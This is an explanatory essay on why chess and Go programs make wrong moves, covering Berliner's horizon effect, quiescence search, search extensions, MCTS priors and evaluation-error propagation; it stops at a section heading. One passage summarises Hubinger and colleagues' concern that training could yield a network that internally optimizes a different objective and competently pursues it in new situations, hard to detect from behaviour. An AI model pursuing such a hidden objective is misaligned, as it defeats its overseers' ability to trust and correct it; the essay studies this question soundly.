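# Horizon-effect errors and heuristic blind spots: what a wrong move shows about search, evaluation and pattern matching

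## Three sources of a wrong move

A program that plays chess, Go or a similar board game can choose its moves by search, evaluation or pattern matching. Search works through possible continuations one move at a time, evaluation assigns a number to a position as it stands, and pattern matching applies patterns learned in training. Strong programs combine these methods, and each produces a different kind of error. In 1973 the computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner named the *horizon effect*, the error that arises when a consequence falls just beyond the depth at which a search stops. Trained neural networks have brought another kind of failure, the *heuristic blind spot*, which is a class of positions that a learned rule gets wrong because it ignores a feature that changes the answer.

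Programmers study such errors to fix them. Researchers also study them to learn how neural networks work, because a network's mistakes may be evidence of how it chooses its moves, and in particular of whether it looks ahead at all.

### The game tree

A game in which two players alternate moves, with no hidden information and no chance, can be represented as a *game tree*. The root is the present position, each branch is a legal move leading to a new position, and the leaves are finished games. One move by one player is a *ply*. If every position has w legal moves, a tree d plies deep has w^d leaves.

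The *minimax* procedure works out the value of the root from the leaves upward. A position takes the value of its best successor when the program is to move, and of the successor worst for the program when the opponent is to move. If the program searches every line to the end of the game, minimax gives the exact result under perfect play. No computer can do this for chess. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) puts the chess tree at about 10^47 positions, which would take 10^38 seconds to search at a nanosecond each.

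Programs since the 1950s have therefore cut the tree off at a chosen depth and applied a *static evaluation* there, a score for the position that takes no account of further moves. Write h(s) for the static evaluation of position s, and V_d(s) for the value that a search of d plies assigns to it. Depth-limited search is then a short recursion:

V_0(s) = h(s)

V_d(s) = the best of V_(d−1)(s′) over all successors s′ of s

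"Best" means highest on the program's turn and lowest on the opponent's. If the game ends before the search reaches its limit, the program uses the actual result.

A small tree in Plaat's book shows the effect of cutting a search short. The program has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies to A lead to results of 6, 1 and 2, those to B to 3, 4 and 2, and those to C to 1, 6 and 5. The opponent picks the lowest result each time, so the moves are worth 1, 2 and 1, and B is best. A search that stops after one ply scores the moves by material alone, which Plaat sets at 2, 7 and 1. It also chooses B, but it values the root at 7 instead of 2. Such an error leads to a wrong move only if it changes the order of the moves. If the material counts of A and B were exchanged, for example, the same search would choose A.

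Chess programs traditionally computed h(s) as a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Plaat calls such functions crude approximations in almost all games. They score only the current position, so the search has to find what is about to happen.

### Networks and the search they guide

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that replaced the hand-made evaluation with a neural network. For a position s, the network computes a probability p_a for every legal move a and a number v that predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The *policy network* produces the probabilities and the *value network* produces the prediction, although in AlphaZero the two share most of their layers.

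The simplest way to play with such a network is to make its top-rated move and do nothing else. This is called a *greedy policy*, and it can be very strong. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with one pass through the network per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the network of KataGo, the leading open-source Go program of its time, plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search.

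In competition these programs add *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows its tree one position at a time. Each round follows moves down from the root until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, scores it with the value network, and includes the score in the running average of every move on the path. The usual measure of the search budget is *visits*, the number of positions the program examines this way before it moves. When the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

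On the way down, the program takes at each position the move a with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · p_a · √N(s) / (1 + n(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a, n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, N(s) is the sum of those counts over all moves, and c is a constant. The term after the plus sign makes the search explore. It is proportional to the policy's probability for the move, called the *prior* in this role, and it shrinks as n(s,a) grows. The rule, commonly called PUCT, is handcrafted. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) points out that its exploration term grows with the square root of N, whereas UCB1, the better-founded rule it departs from, uses the square root of log N.

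The prior determines how soon the search first tries a move. Suppose a position has two legal moves, c is 1, and an untried move counts as having value zero. The policy gives 0.99 to a decent move whose average value stays at 0.5, and 0.01 to a move that wins. With this formula, the search visits the decent move about 2,700 times before it tries the winning one. AlphaZero's training searches had only 800 visits each. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) identifies this as a weakness of the method at small budgets. It also shows that the prior's influence fades roughly as 1/√N. A longer search therefore relies more on the values it has found, and can correct a policy mistake that a short search would leave in place.

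MCTS also differs from minimax in that it averages the values in a subtree. Silver and colleagues argue that errors in the network's estimates therefore tend to cancel. Minimax passes the largest errors up to the root. The averaging search can be selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it beat without losing any of 100 games.

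Training ties the policy to the search. AlphaZero starts from random weights and plays against itself, running MCTS before every move. Each search yields a set of move probabilities π, in proportion to the visits at the root, and each game yields a result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

together with a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result. The sum pulls the policy's probabilities towards those of the search. The improved policy guides the next searches, which supply better targets, and so on round the loop. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the same arrangement under the name expert iteration, with a slow tree search as the expert and a fast network as its apprentice.

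A policy trained this way imitates a search in a single pass through the network. It can inherit the search's errors as well as its skill. If a search of 800 visits regularly misses a resource in some type of position, the network learns from its training targets to miss it too. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the search occasionally tries neglected moves.

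### What counts as an error

Calling a move wrong requires a standard. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016), a study of blunders by human chess players, uses minimax to define an error as a move that worsens the result under perfect play, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. "Error" has the same meaning here. Every position therefore offers at least one move that is not an error, and a player in a lost position cannot err.

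Only a *tablebase* can apply this standard with certainty. A tablebase is a database that gives the exact result of every position with few pieces, currently up to seven in chess. Its makers build it by working backwards from positions where the game is over. An ordinary chess program cannot replace a tablebase, Anderson and colleagues explain, because the program may score one move above another when both lead to the same result. In positions with more pieces, a "wrong" move is usually one that a much stronger program rejects, so the label is only as reliable as that program.

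The definition ignores practical chances, so two drawing moves count as equal even if one sets the opponent harder problems. Anderson and colleagues mention softer definitions that would count the difference, but don't use them. The definition also ignores how quickly a move wins. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, which tests Leela Chess Zero against tablebases, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) accept any move that keeps the win, even if it delays mate. A program could keep a win on every move and still allow a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues leave the question of how often this happens to later work.

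### Where the fault can lie

A wrong move can come from search, evaluation or pattern matching. The search may stop before it reaches the consequence that matters. It may reach the relevant position, but the evaluation of that position may be wrong. Or the player may misapply a learned rule, choosing a move because the position resembles others in which that move was good.

These sources depend on one another. A perfect static evaluation would make searching beyond one ply unnecessary, and unlimited search would make evaluation unnecessary. A search that stops too soon therefore causes a wrong move only when the evaluation at the stopping point is wrong. The fault lies with the depth if a few more plies would reveal the consequence, and with the evaluation if it misjudges a whole type of position at every depth the program can reach. Evaluation and learned rules also overlap, since a value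 network is itself a set of learned patterns.

Haque and colleagues' endgames show that the policy and the value network can fail separately. In one position the queen move Qg1 wins and Qa1 only draws. The policy gives Qa1 the higher probability, 0.1065 against 0.0974, but the value network scores the position after Qg1 at 0.3477 and the position after Qa1 at 0.0067, and the search corrects the policy's error within a few visits. In another position the pawn move d4 wins and the king move Kb3 draws. The policy ranks these moves correctly, 0.3563 against 0.348, but the value network scores the drawing move higher, 0.1457 against 0.1053. A greedy policy would have won this game. The search plays Kb3 at every budget up to 1,600 visits and settles on d4 only from about 2,700, when the tree is deep enough to confirm the win. The wrong move at 1,600 visits comes from both a bad evaluation and a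 search that ended too early, and attributing it to only one of them would be arbitrary.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found the same result in a much smaller game, one that can be enumerated in full. An AlphaZero network trained on this game could play near-optimally and still misjudge positions badly. In one example, the policy picks a winning move while the value output predicts a loss.

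### Search or a collection of heuristics

When Leela runs with its outside search switched on, an investigator can find the fault directly by reading the priors, values and visit counts. A greedy policy leaves no such record because it runs no search outside the network. Its errors may come from misapplied rules, but a network with many layers could also carry out some search internally, and that search could also stop too soon.

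The question also arises outside games. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger et al. (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. They worry that training might produce a network that is an optimizer but has a different objective from the one it was trained on. Such a network could competently pursue the wrong objective in new situations. Training might instead produce a network of highly tuned heuristics, where all the search happens during training and only the rules that worked remain in the network.

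Chess and Go are among their examples. They argue that rules fixed in training have to work for every position that may arise, whereas a search only has to solve the current one. In their view, the advantage of search grows as positions become more varied. They thought it plausible that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search internally. Networks have since learned to play very well in a single pass. Either some of them learned to search, or heuristics can do more than the argument implies.

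Heuristics can work well in other domains. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed how several language models do arithmetic. They found that the models use many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than a general procedure or a store of memorised answers. On the problem 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron raises the score of answers between 150 and 180, others raise the scores of answers that fit other patterns, and 158 gets the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is too coarse to give the answer alone, but together they are right most of the time.

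Some systems may fall between a bag of heuristics and a full search. Here, *look-ahead* means computing the present move from representations of later moves, whether in an outside search or inside a network. This definition is less demanding than Hubinger and colleagues', since a network could represent one likely continuation without comparing alternatives or scoring them against an objective. Jenner and colleagues report evidence of look-ahead in Leela's policy network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly loosens the definition of planning, requiring that an agent predict the consequences of future actions by any method.

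Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, define planning by its effects. They ask whether an agent generalises across a huge range of situations, learns from little data and does better with extra time to compute. They also ask how to describe a network that has learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. AlphaZero's policy, trained to reproduce the output of a search, approximates that case. By their behavioural test, a good enough imitation counts as planning. For Hubinger and colleagues, the answer depends on the network's internal structure, because behaviour alone never makes a system an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in very reliably without optimizing anything.

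Behaviour is still often the only evidence available. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer, since methods for reading a network's internals are limited and the concept has no precise general definition. Correct moves help little, because a good search and a good set of rules will mostly produce the same ones. Errors are more informative. A search that stops too soon should fail more often as the decisive consequence moves further away, while a misapplied rule should fail wherever its pattern misleads, even when the refutation is one ply away. But a policy trained to imitate a shallow search can reproduce its depth-related errors without searching.

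## How a depth-limited search hides a loss it cannot avoid

When a search that stops at a fixed depth finds a loss that no move prevents, it may give up more material on moves that only postpone the loss past the last ply it examines. This is the horizon effect, which researchers had noticed in game-playing programs since 1952. Berliner described it in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and analysed it through chess positions in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). The best programs of the time searched about five plies. None had held a rating above class C, which lay just below the median for human tournament players, and they had made almost no progress since 1968. Berliner concluded that the usual design had reached its limits.

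### The trapped bishop

The simplest example is a one-ply search of one of Berliner's positions, in which White's queen can capture a rook and even the material count. The search plays the capture because it stops before Black's reply, which takes the queen.

Programmers already had an answer to this, called *quiescence search*. At the last ply the program doesn't apply the static evaluation h straight away. It first tries further captures until the position is calm enough to score. If Q(s) is the resulting value of position s, then

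Q(s) = the better of h(s) and the best Q(s′) over all captures leading from s to s′

Here "better" and "best" mean better and best for the player to move. The comparison includes the static score h(s) because neither player has to capture. The program then searches d plies as before, but scores the positions at the end of the search with Q instead of h.

In Berliner's main example, White has a bishop on a4, and Black's queenside pawns are about to win it. The retreat 1.Bb3 fails because Black replies 1...c4 and then takes the bishop with a pawn. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), first published in German in 1983, gives the moves in modern notation.

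Suppose the program searches three plies and then runs a capture search. It tries 1.Bb3 c4 followed by any second move for White. The capture search finds that the pawn takes the bishop, so the program scores the line as the loss of a bishop.

The program also tries 1.e5, a pawn push that attacks Black's knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level. Black does better with 1...dxe5, and White's reply 2.Bb3 completes the three plies. Black then has no capture that wins the bishop, and the capture search doesn't try ...c4 because it isn't a capture. The line therefore scores as the loss of one pawn, and the program plays 1.e5.

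After 1...dxe5 the bishop is as badly placed as before. The program searches again and finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop. On the usual scale a pawn counts 1, a bishop or knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so the exchange loses 2 points and again appears to save 3. The apparent gain is small, since White could at least take a pawn for the trapped bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

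He called this the *negative horizon effect*, in which the program makes diversions that only delay an unavoidable consequence. A quiescence search helps to cause the problem as well as to cure it, because the program considers every move in the main search but only captures afterwards. A diversion uses up the depth of the main search, so the quiet move that matters falls in the quiescence search, where the program doesn't consider it.

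The damage can change the result of a game. Friedel shows an endgame in which Black wins easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s tried to save the rook with 1...f6 2.Bxf6 e5 3.Bxe5 d4 4.Bxd4 c3 5.Bxc3, and losing these four pawns turned a win into a draw.

### What a delay costs

The bishop example follows a general rule. Suppose a player is certain to lose material worth L, and let t be the smallest search depth at which the loss appears in the score. For the bishop, t is 3 because the main search has to include 1.Bb3, 1...c4 and one more White move before the capture search can find the rest. Suppose the player can delay the loss with an exchange that gives up material worth c, takes 2k plies (k moves by each side) and leaves the threat unchanged. For the push 1.e5 and the reply 1...dxe5, c = 1 and k = 1.

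A search of d plies then gives these scores, relative to the present material:

Accept the loss: 0 if d < t, and −L if d ≥ t

Delay it: −c if d < t + 2k, and −(c + L) if d ≥ t + 2k

When d is below t, the search finds no loss and has no reason to pay for a delay. When d is at least t + 2k, it finds the loss in both lines and accepts it at once, which is correct. In between it compares −L with −c. The search therefore prefers the delay when

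c < L and t ≤ d < t + 2k

For the bishop this means a depth of three or four plies. A shallower search isn't safe either, because the loss comes within its range as the game goes on.

After the delaying exchange, the program searches again from the new position. The loss is again t plies away, and what the player has already given up is common to every line, so it doesn't affect the choice. If another delay would lose less than L, the program chooses it. If the delays lose c₁, c₂ and so on, the player eventually loses all of those amounts plus L.

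A deeper search may need several delays in the same line to push the loss out of range. If all delays have the same cost and length, the number it needs is

m = ⌊(d − t)/2k⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. The search chooses this course only if m delays are available and their total cost, mc, is less than L.

Suppose the program is certain to lose a rook, so L = 5, with t = 3. It has four delaying exchanges, each losing 2 and lasting two plies. Searching three plies, it compares −5 with −2 and makes the first exchange. On its next turn it is already 2 down, so it compares −7 with −4 and makes the second exchange, then later the third and fourth. It has then given up 8 and has no delays left, so it loses the rook too, for a total loss of 13.

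| Search depth | Delays needed to hide the loss | Cost of those delays | Delays played in the game | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

At five plies, the program needs two delays in each line it prefers. It keeps delaying while at least two remain, and stops after three moves with one delay unused. At seven plies, it would have to sacrifice 6 points of material to hide a loss of 5, so it gives up the rook immediately. The improvement from five plies to seven is much larger than from three to five.

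The more valuable the threatened piece, the deeper a search can be and still make this error. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) gives a position, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which Black is about to lose the queen. Black can block the bishop with a pawn four times, playing ...b2 Bxb2, ...c3 Bxc3, ...d4 Bxd4 and ...e5 Bxe5. These moves fill an eight-ply search. A program whose quiescence search covers only captures may then score the line as the loss of four pawns and choose it over losing the queen.

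### Gains taken too early

The same mechanism can make a program take something it should have left alone. Berliner called this the *positive horizon effect* and thought other researchers had largely overlooked it.

In his first example, White would like a knight on e5, a strong central square. The immediate 1.Ne5 achieves nothing, because Black drives the knight away with ...d6. A five-ply search finds this reply. It also finds that White can first exchange a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and play Ne5 on the fifth. The search stops there, before Black can play ...d6 on the sixth ply, so the evaluation rewards the knight on e5. The program finds ...d6 a move later, but by then it has already exchanged the pawns and can't undo it.

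The exchanges in this line, like the pawn sacrifices in the bishop example, use up plies until the move that spoils the plan falls outside the search. The exchanges lose no material, so a count of pieces gives no reason to reject them.

In another position, White can open the h-file with a pawn exchange and then place a rook on it. A three-ply search stops there, with White in control of the file. Black's next move, ...Rh8, contests the file and removes most of the advantage. White should play Rh1 first, since Black cannot stop White from opening the file later. The program rejects that order because its search then includes ...Rh8, and the file no longer scores as White's. Human players have a maxim that you should not open a file until you are ready to use it. Berliner doubted that a program could apply it easily, because judging when you are ready requires looking at what both sides can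 do next.

The last of these examples involves a real gain. White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it to d7 at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, which a three-ply search counts as a gain, but White then has to mate with a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. White could instead play Be5 and Bd4, after which Black can't stop the pawn from queening or trade the knight for it. The program pushes the pawn at once because this larger gain lies beyond its search depth.

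Both plans keep White's winning position, so under perfect play the push to d7 isn't an error. Berliner still counted it as a fault because it makes the win much harder. He didn't think a slightly deeper search would solve the problem, and wrote that even a five-ply search could hardly be expected to find the better plan. The program would need to recognise that it has a pawn it can promote, treat it as "money in the bank", and compare the ways of using it before choosing one.

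### The evaluation and the stopping rule

Berliner's 1973 paper attributes the horizon effect to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rule that ends the search, not to depth alone. With a perfect evaluation, the position after a delaying exchange would score −(c + L) even if the search stopped there, so there would be no horizon effect.

Berliner says practical programs evaluate some term "prematurely", meaning while a player can still force a noticeable change in it without giving anything back elsewhere. In the bishop example the term is material. In the knight example it is the value of a piece in the centre, which a quiescence search that examines only captures does not settle.

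Kaindl (1988), in *Minimaxing*, turns this into a definition. A position s is *n-ply-quiescent* if its static score equals the value of a full search n plies deep:

V_n(s) = h(s)

For practical programs, Kaindl would accept a small difference instead of exact equality. His definition makes quiescence depend on the evaluation function as well as on the game, so a position can be quiescent for a program that counts only material but not for one that also scores knight placement. Kaindl assumes that static scores are much more reliable in quiescent positions, and that these make up only a small share of the positions a search reaches. He could not analyse the resulting model mathematically, so its explanation of why deeper search helps remains a conjecture.

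The position after 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 shows how the test works. If the evaluation counts only material and includes the capture search, searching one more ply doesn't change the score, because Black's ...c4 wins nothing by itself. Searching two more plies includes White's reply, and the capture search then finds that the bishop is lost. The position is therefore one-ply-quiescent but not two-ply-quiescent, and a program that tests only one ply ahead would accept the misleading score.

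### Extending the search

If the evaluation can't be perfect, a programmer can try to choose better places to stop, for example by adding more moves to the quiescence search. Marsland describes versions that range from the captures in a single exchange to all captures and all replies to check. Ideally, he would also include advances by passed pawns and selected checks. He found the methods of the time weak on forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and on threats of mate.

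Widening the quiescence search further to include threats creates a new problem, because the best defence to a threat is usually a quiet move. The program overrates the threat if it leaves out the quiet replies, but including every reply can make the number of positions grow enormously. Brian Sheppard, whose company sold the Scrabble program Maven, made this point in an online exchange begun by McCracken (1995), *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?*. He preferred to keep the quiescence search small and examine as many positions as possible in the main search, where the program considers every move.

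Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the 1960s program Mac Hack, tried something more limited. Whenever the search found a new best line, his program extended that line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. This is enough in the bishop example, because the loss appears within two plies of 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3. But Berliner pointed out that two extra plies expose only a threat that takes one move to carry out, so longer threats remain hidden. He concluded that programmers could not deal with the effect "by merely shifting the horizon".

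Searching every line more deeply also took much longer. Berliner estimated that each additional two plies multiplied the time by about 20. In the worked example above, the error disappears when the depth rises from three plies to seven, which by his estimate takes about 400 times as long.

Later programs instead extended the search after particular moves. Robert Hyatt, one of the programmers of the 1983 world computer chess champion Cray Blitz, explains the reasoning in *Re: What is horizon effect?* (2006). The most common delaying moves are checks and captures, because the opponent usually has to answer them. A player whose queen is trapped can give one check after another until the search runs out of plies. A *check extension* therefore searches one ply deeper after each check. A *recapture extension* does something similar for exchanges, so that a capture and the reply to it no longer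 use two full plies.

In terms of the earlier condition, suppose the program adds e plies for each delaying exchange. The loss moves 2k plies further away, but the end of the search moves e plies further as well. The program then goes wrong only when

t ≤ d < t + 2k − e

If e equals 2k, the delay gains nothing. A check and its reply take two plies, and a one-ply extension restores one of them, so a player can still hide the loss but needs about twice as many checks. Neither extension would have affected 1.e5 in the bishop example, since that move is neither a check nor a capture.

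More generous extensions can do more harm than good. Ken Thompson, a co-author of the champion program Belle, once changed it to count each capture as half a ply. Kaindl reports that Thompson reversed the change after bad results in several games. Captures are also the usual way to refute poor moves, so the program had to search all those refutations more deeply.

With *singular extensions*, a program doesn't need a list of the kinds of move to search more deeply. A move is singular if it scores better than every alternative by a set margin, and the program then extends the search along it. The only good answer to a delaying move often meets this test, whether or not the delaying move is a check or a capture. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) stress that the technique needs no chess knowledge, because it uses the search's own results. They credit it, more than raw speed, with their program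 ChipTest's victory in the 1987 North American championship. The technique doesn't extend the search when the opponent has two equally good answers to a delaying move, since neither is singular.

H. G. Muller, another engine programmer, replied in the discussion Hyatt had joined and proposed counting depth with a separate budget of plies for each player (Muller, 2006). A delaying exchange uses up the budget of the player who starts it. The opponent's forced recapture uses none of the opponent's budget, so the opponent still has enough plies left to carry out the threat. Muller measures how forced a move is by what it captures plus how much it reduces the threat against the player making it, so moving an attacked, undefended queen to safety counts as highly as recapturing a queen. He was still developing the engine and gave no results.

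Some of these additions have become less useful as the rest of the search has improved. Stockfish dropped its check extension on 9 February 2024. The change record in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240209-1806* (2024) lists a test of 52,288 games at a short time limit, with 13,578 wins, 13,371 losses and the rest draws. Engine programmers disagree about how far this result applies. In the forum discussion *Why is Stockfish removing killer moves in move ordering ?*, one programmer said that check extensions still helped his engine solve tactical positions faster. Another replied that they do add strength in engines below the top level.

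Berliner wanted to abandon the fixed depth. He thought a program should stop at a position only once every term in its evaluation has settled, and should follow the same rules throughout the search. His own program, CAPS-II, applied part of this plan, dealing only with winning and losing material. It regularly searched ten plies when the best conventional programs searched five, because it considered only 1.5 to 3 moves per position. CAPS-II solved some problems that were too deep for its rivals, but failed on others that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and it didn't play good chess overall. Berliner accepted that any real program needs some limit on depth or time, and therefore has to tolerate some error.

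### The errors of a shallow search

These mechanisms predict a recognisable pattern of mistakes. If a player has n delaying exchanges of equal cost and length, a program without extensions accepts the loss immediately once its depth reaches

d* = t + 2k · min(n, ⌊L/c⌋)

At that depth, either the player has too few delays to hide the loss or the delays give up more than the loss would. In the earlier example, d* is 3 + 2 · 2 = 7, as in the table. If the delays give up different amounts, or one of them changes the threat, the calculation is more complicated but the principle is the same. An investigator who knows the position can work out how much extra depth should remove the error, then run the deeper search to check. Some evaluation errors don't follow this pattern because they remain after any practical increase in depth.

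The mistakes should also come in series. A program that gives up a pawn to postpone a loss will face the same decision on its next turn and give up another pawn if it can. Each sacrifice is smaller than the loss it postpones, but their total may be much larger. Hyatt recalls an early tournament game in which a program had won a piece, worth three pawns, and was bound to lose it again. Giving up a pawn seemed to leave the program two pawns ahead. It repeated this calculation until it had no more pawns to give, and then lost the piece anyway.

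The pattern depends on what else is on the board. If the player has no delaying moves, n is zero and the error disappears, even though the loss is as far away as before. Adding a harmless check or a spare pawn could bring it back. The horizon effect therefore differs from an ordinary failure to look far enough. Berliner gives an example of the ordinary failure, in which White can force mate by sacrificing the queen, but the sequence takes 19 plies. A five-ply program misses the mate because the sequence is too long, even without delaying moves to hide it.

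The formula also explains why deeper searches should make this error less often. McCracken had read the papers of the 1970s and found it hard to construct a sensible position that would mislead a search of eight to ten plies or more. To hide a loss from such a search, a player has to give up so much material in delaying moves that the total soon exceeds the loss. The term ⌊L/c⌋ in the formula expresses this limit. If the loss is a bishop and each delay gives up a pawn, the error disappears by t + 6 at the latest.

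Other evidence supports him. According to Kaindl, Berliner himself reported in 1981 that the horizon effect seldom changes the move a sufficiently deep search plays. Friedel tried the rook endgame on a modern engine running in a web browser, and the engine won for Black even with a thousandth of a second per move.

McCracken saw that his argument has an exception, because some delaying moves give up no material. A player facing a slow attack may be able to chase a valuable enemy piece around the board for several moves, delaying the attack each time without losing anything. With c at zero, the loss of material no longer sets a limit, and the error lasts until the search is deep enough to exhaust all the delays. The result can be worse if the attack was avoidable, because the player may chase with the piece that should have stayed to defend. McCracken admitted that he had trouble constructing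 examples.

In his reply, Sheppard said that such errors happen all the time. A search that examines every move looks for the highest score, and each score is the true value of a position plus any evaluation error, so the search finds large errors as readily as large true values. One badly misjudged position among many thousands can therefore decide the move, if the program can force the game towards it. This weakens the argument from rarity, although Sheppard gave no figures for how often it happens. He also thought that more depth was the only reliable remedy for evaluation errors. Hyatt similarly said in 2006 that the effect was much less obvious than it had been at four or five plies, but that every program still had a limit and there would always be positions beyond it.

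Sheppard added that a strong human opponent could steer the game into such positions. Friedel did this in 1983 against the CC Sensory 9, a chess computer. The computer, playing Black, had a knight on h1 that White's king could take from g2, but taking it loses because Black's king then advances to support the pawns. Friedel instead played 1.Kf3, moving away from the knight. The computer's search found that after the winning 1...Ke5, White would win the knight with 2.Kg2. It played 1...c4 to postpone this, and after 2.Bxc4 Ke5 3.Bg8 it gave up another pawn with 3...b3. White took that pawn too, returned for the knight and drew. Friedel explains that if the king had stayed on g2, the computer would have found that the knight was lost whatever it played, and would have gone on to win.

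## Errors that deeper search does not correct

Sheppard thought that more depth was the only reliable remedy for evaluation errors. Extra depth works when it takes the search past the positions that the program evaluates wrongly, but the later positions often share the feature that caused the error. A program that searches selectively can also use a great deal of computation and still hardly examine the right move.

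### How errors pass through a search

Let v(s) be the exact value of position s under perfect play, and ε(s) the error in its static evaluation, so that

h(s) = v(s) + ε(s)

Whether these errors change the choice of move depends on how they vary from leaf to leaf.

Suppose a game is scored in points, and the program can play A or B. The opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 1 and 3 points to the program, and the replies to B lead to positions worth −1 and 0. The opponent picks the lower value, so A wins by one point and B loses by one. A two-ply search then gives these results:

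| Error in the evaluation | Scores after A | Scores after B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3 | −1, 0 | 1 | −1 | A |
| +4 at every leaf | 5, 7 | 3, 4 | 5 | 3 | A |
| +3 at both leaves under B | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | B |
| +3 at the first leaf under B | 1, 3 | 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| −3 at the first leaf under A | −2, 3 | −1, 0 | −2 | −1 | B |

An evaluation error shared by all the leaves cancels out when the program compares two moves, but an error tied to a feature that arises after only one of them does not. A losing move looks good only if the program overestimates the position after every reply that refutes it. Underestimating the position after a single reply can be enough to hide a winning move, because the opponent then appears to have a refutation.

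If all the leaves under a move have the same error, the search adds that error to the move's true value. Write v(A) and v(B) for the true values of the two moves, and ε_A and ε_B for the errors under them. The search prefers the losing move B when

ε_B − ε_A > v(A) − v(B)

If the evaluation misjudges a feature that is still on the board at the end of every line that matters, a search of twenty plies makes the same mistake as a search of two. The circular groups of stones that KataGo misjudges may be such a feature. The error disappears only when the search reaches positions that the evaluation scores correctly, or the end of the game.

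Independent errors have a different effect. Suppose each leaf in the example is scored 2 points too high or too low, independently and with equal probability. If the program evaluated A and B directly with errors of this kind, it would choose B 25% of the time. The two-ply search chooses B only 16% of the time, because both refutations have to be overrated at once. But if the second reply to B is worth 2 instead of 0, B has only one refutation, and the search chooses B 28% of the time, which is slightly worse than direct evaluation.

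Minimax also shifts the scores. In the original example, the true values of A and B are 1 and −1, but the search scores them at 0.5 and −1.75 on average. Both scores are too low because taking the minimum at the opponent's moves tends to select negative errors.

Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, measured this shift in a real endgame, king and rook against king. They took the exact number of moves to mate from a database and added random noise to it before searching up to 32 plies. The program couldn't recognise mate, so it depended on the noisy numbers at every depth. The search's estimates of the distance to mate were too low, and most of this bias appeared in the first two plies. But the bias affected all moves about equally, so it mostly left their order unchanged. When the noise had a standard deviation of less than three moves, White's play generally improved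 with depth, then levelled off at a quality that depended on the size of the noise.

The averaging in MCTS reduces only independent errors. The average of n independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, has standard deviation σ/√n. An error common to the whole subtree stays the same size however many positions the search adds.

### When deeper search chooses worse

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found a game in which deeper minimax searches consistently make worse choices. Players take turns halving a board of random ones and zeros and discarding one half, and the last square decides the winner. With 15 moves left and only one winning move, a one-ply search chooses correctly 58.8% of the time and a 13-ply search 50.1%, about the same as choosing at random. The values of neighbouring positions in this game are unrelated. When Nau changed the game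 so that neighbouring positions had similar strength, as they usually do in chess, deeper search helped.

A simple calculation by Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, shows where the damage occurs. Suppose an evaluation labels positions as won or lost and is wrong with probability e, independently each time. The player to move has two moves, and the program searches one ply. It misjudges the present position with probability

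e² if both moves win

e(1 − e) if one move wins

1 − (1 − e)² if both moves lose

Suppose a program judges positions as won or lost, and each judgment has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If it searches one move ahead from a position with two legal moves, it misjudges that position 1% of the time when both moves win, 9% when only one wins and 19% when both lose. Searching is therefore less reliable than evaluating the position directly only where every move loses, because one mistake is then enough to make the position look won. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that any game both sides can win must contain some regions where searching deeper makes the score less reliable. They cite an earlier study that found this effect in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgame databases, although deeper search helped in those endgames overall.

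### KataGo against an exact solver

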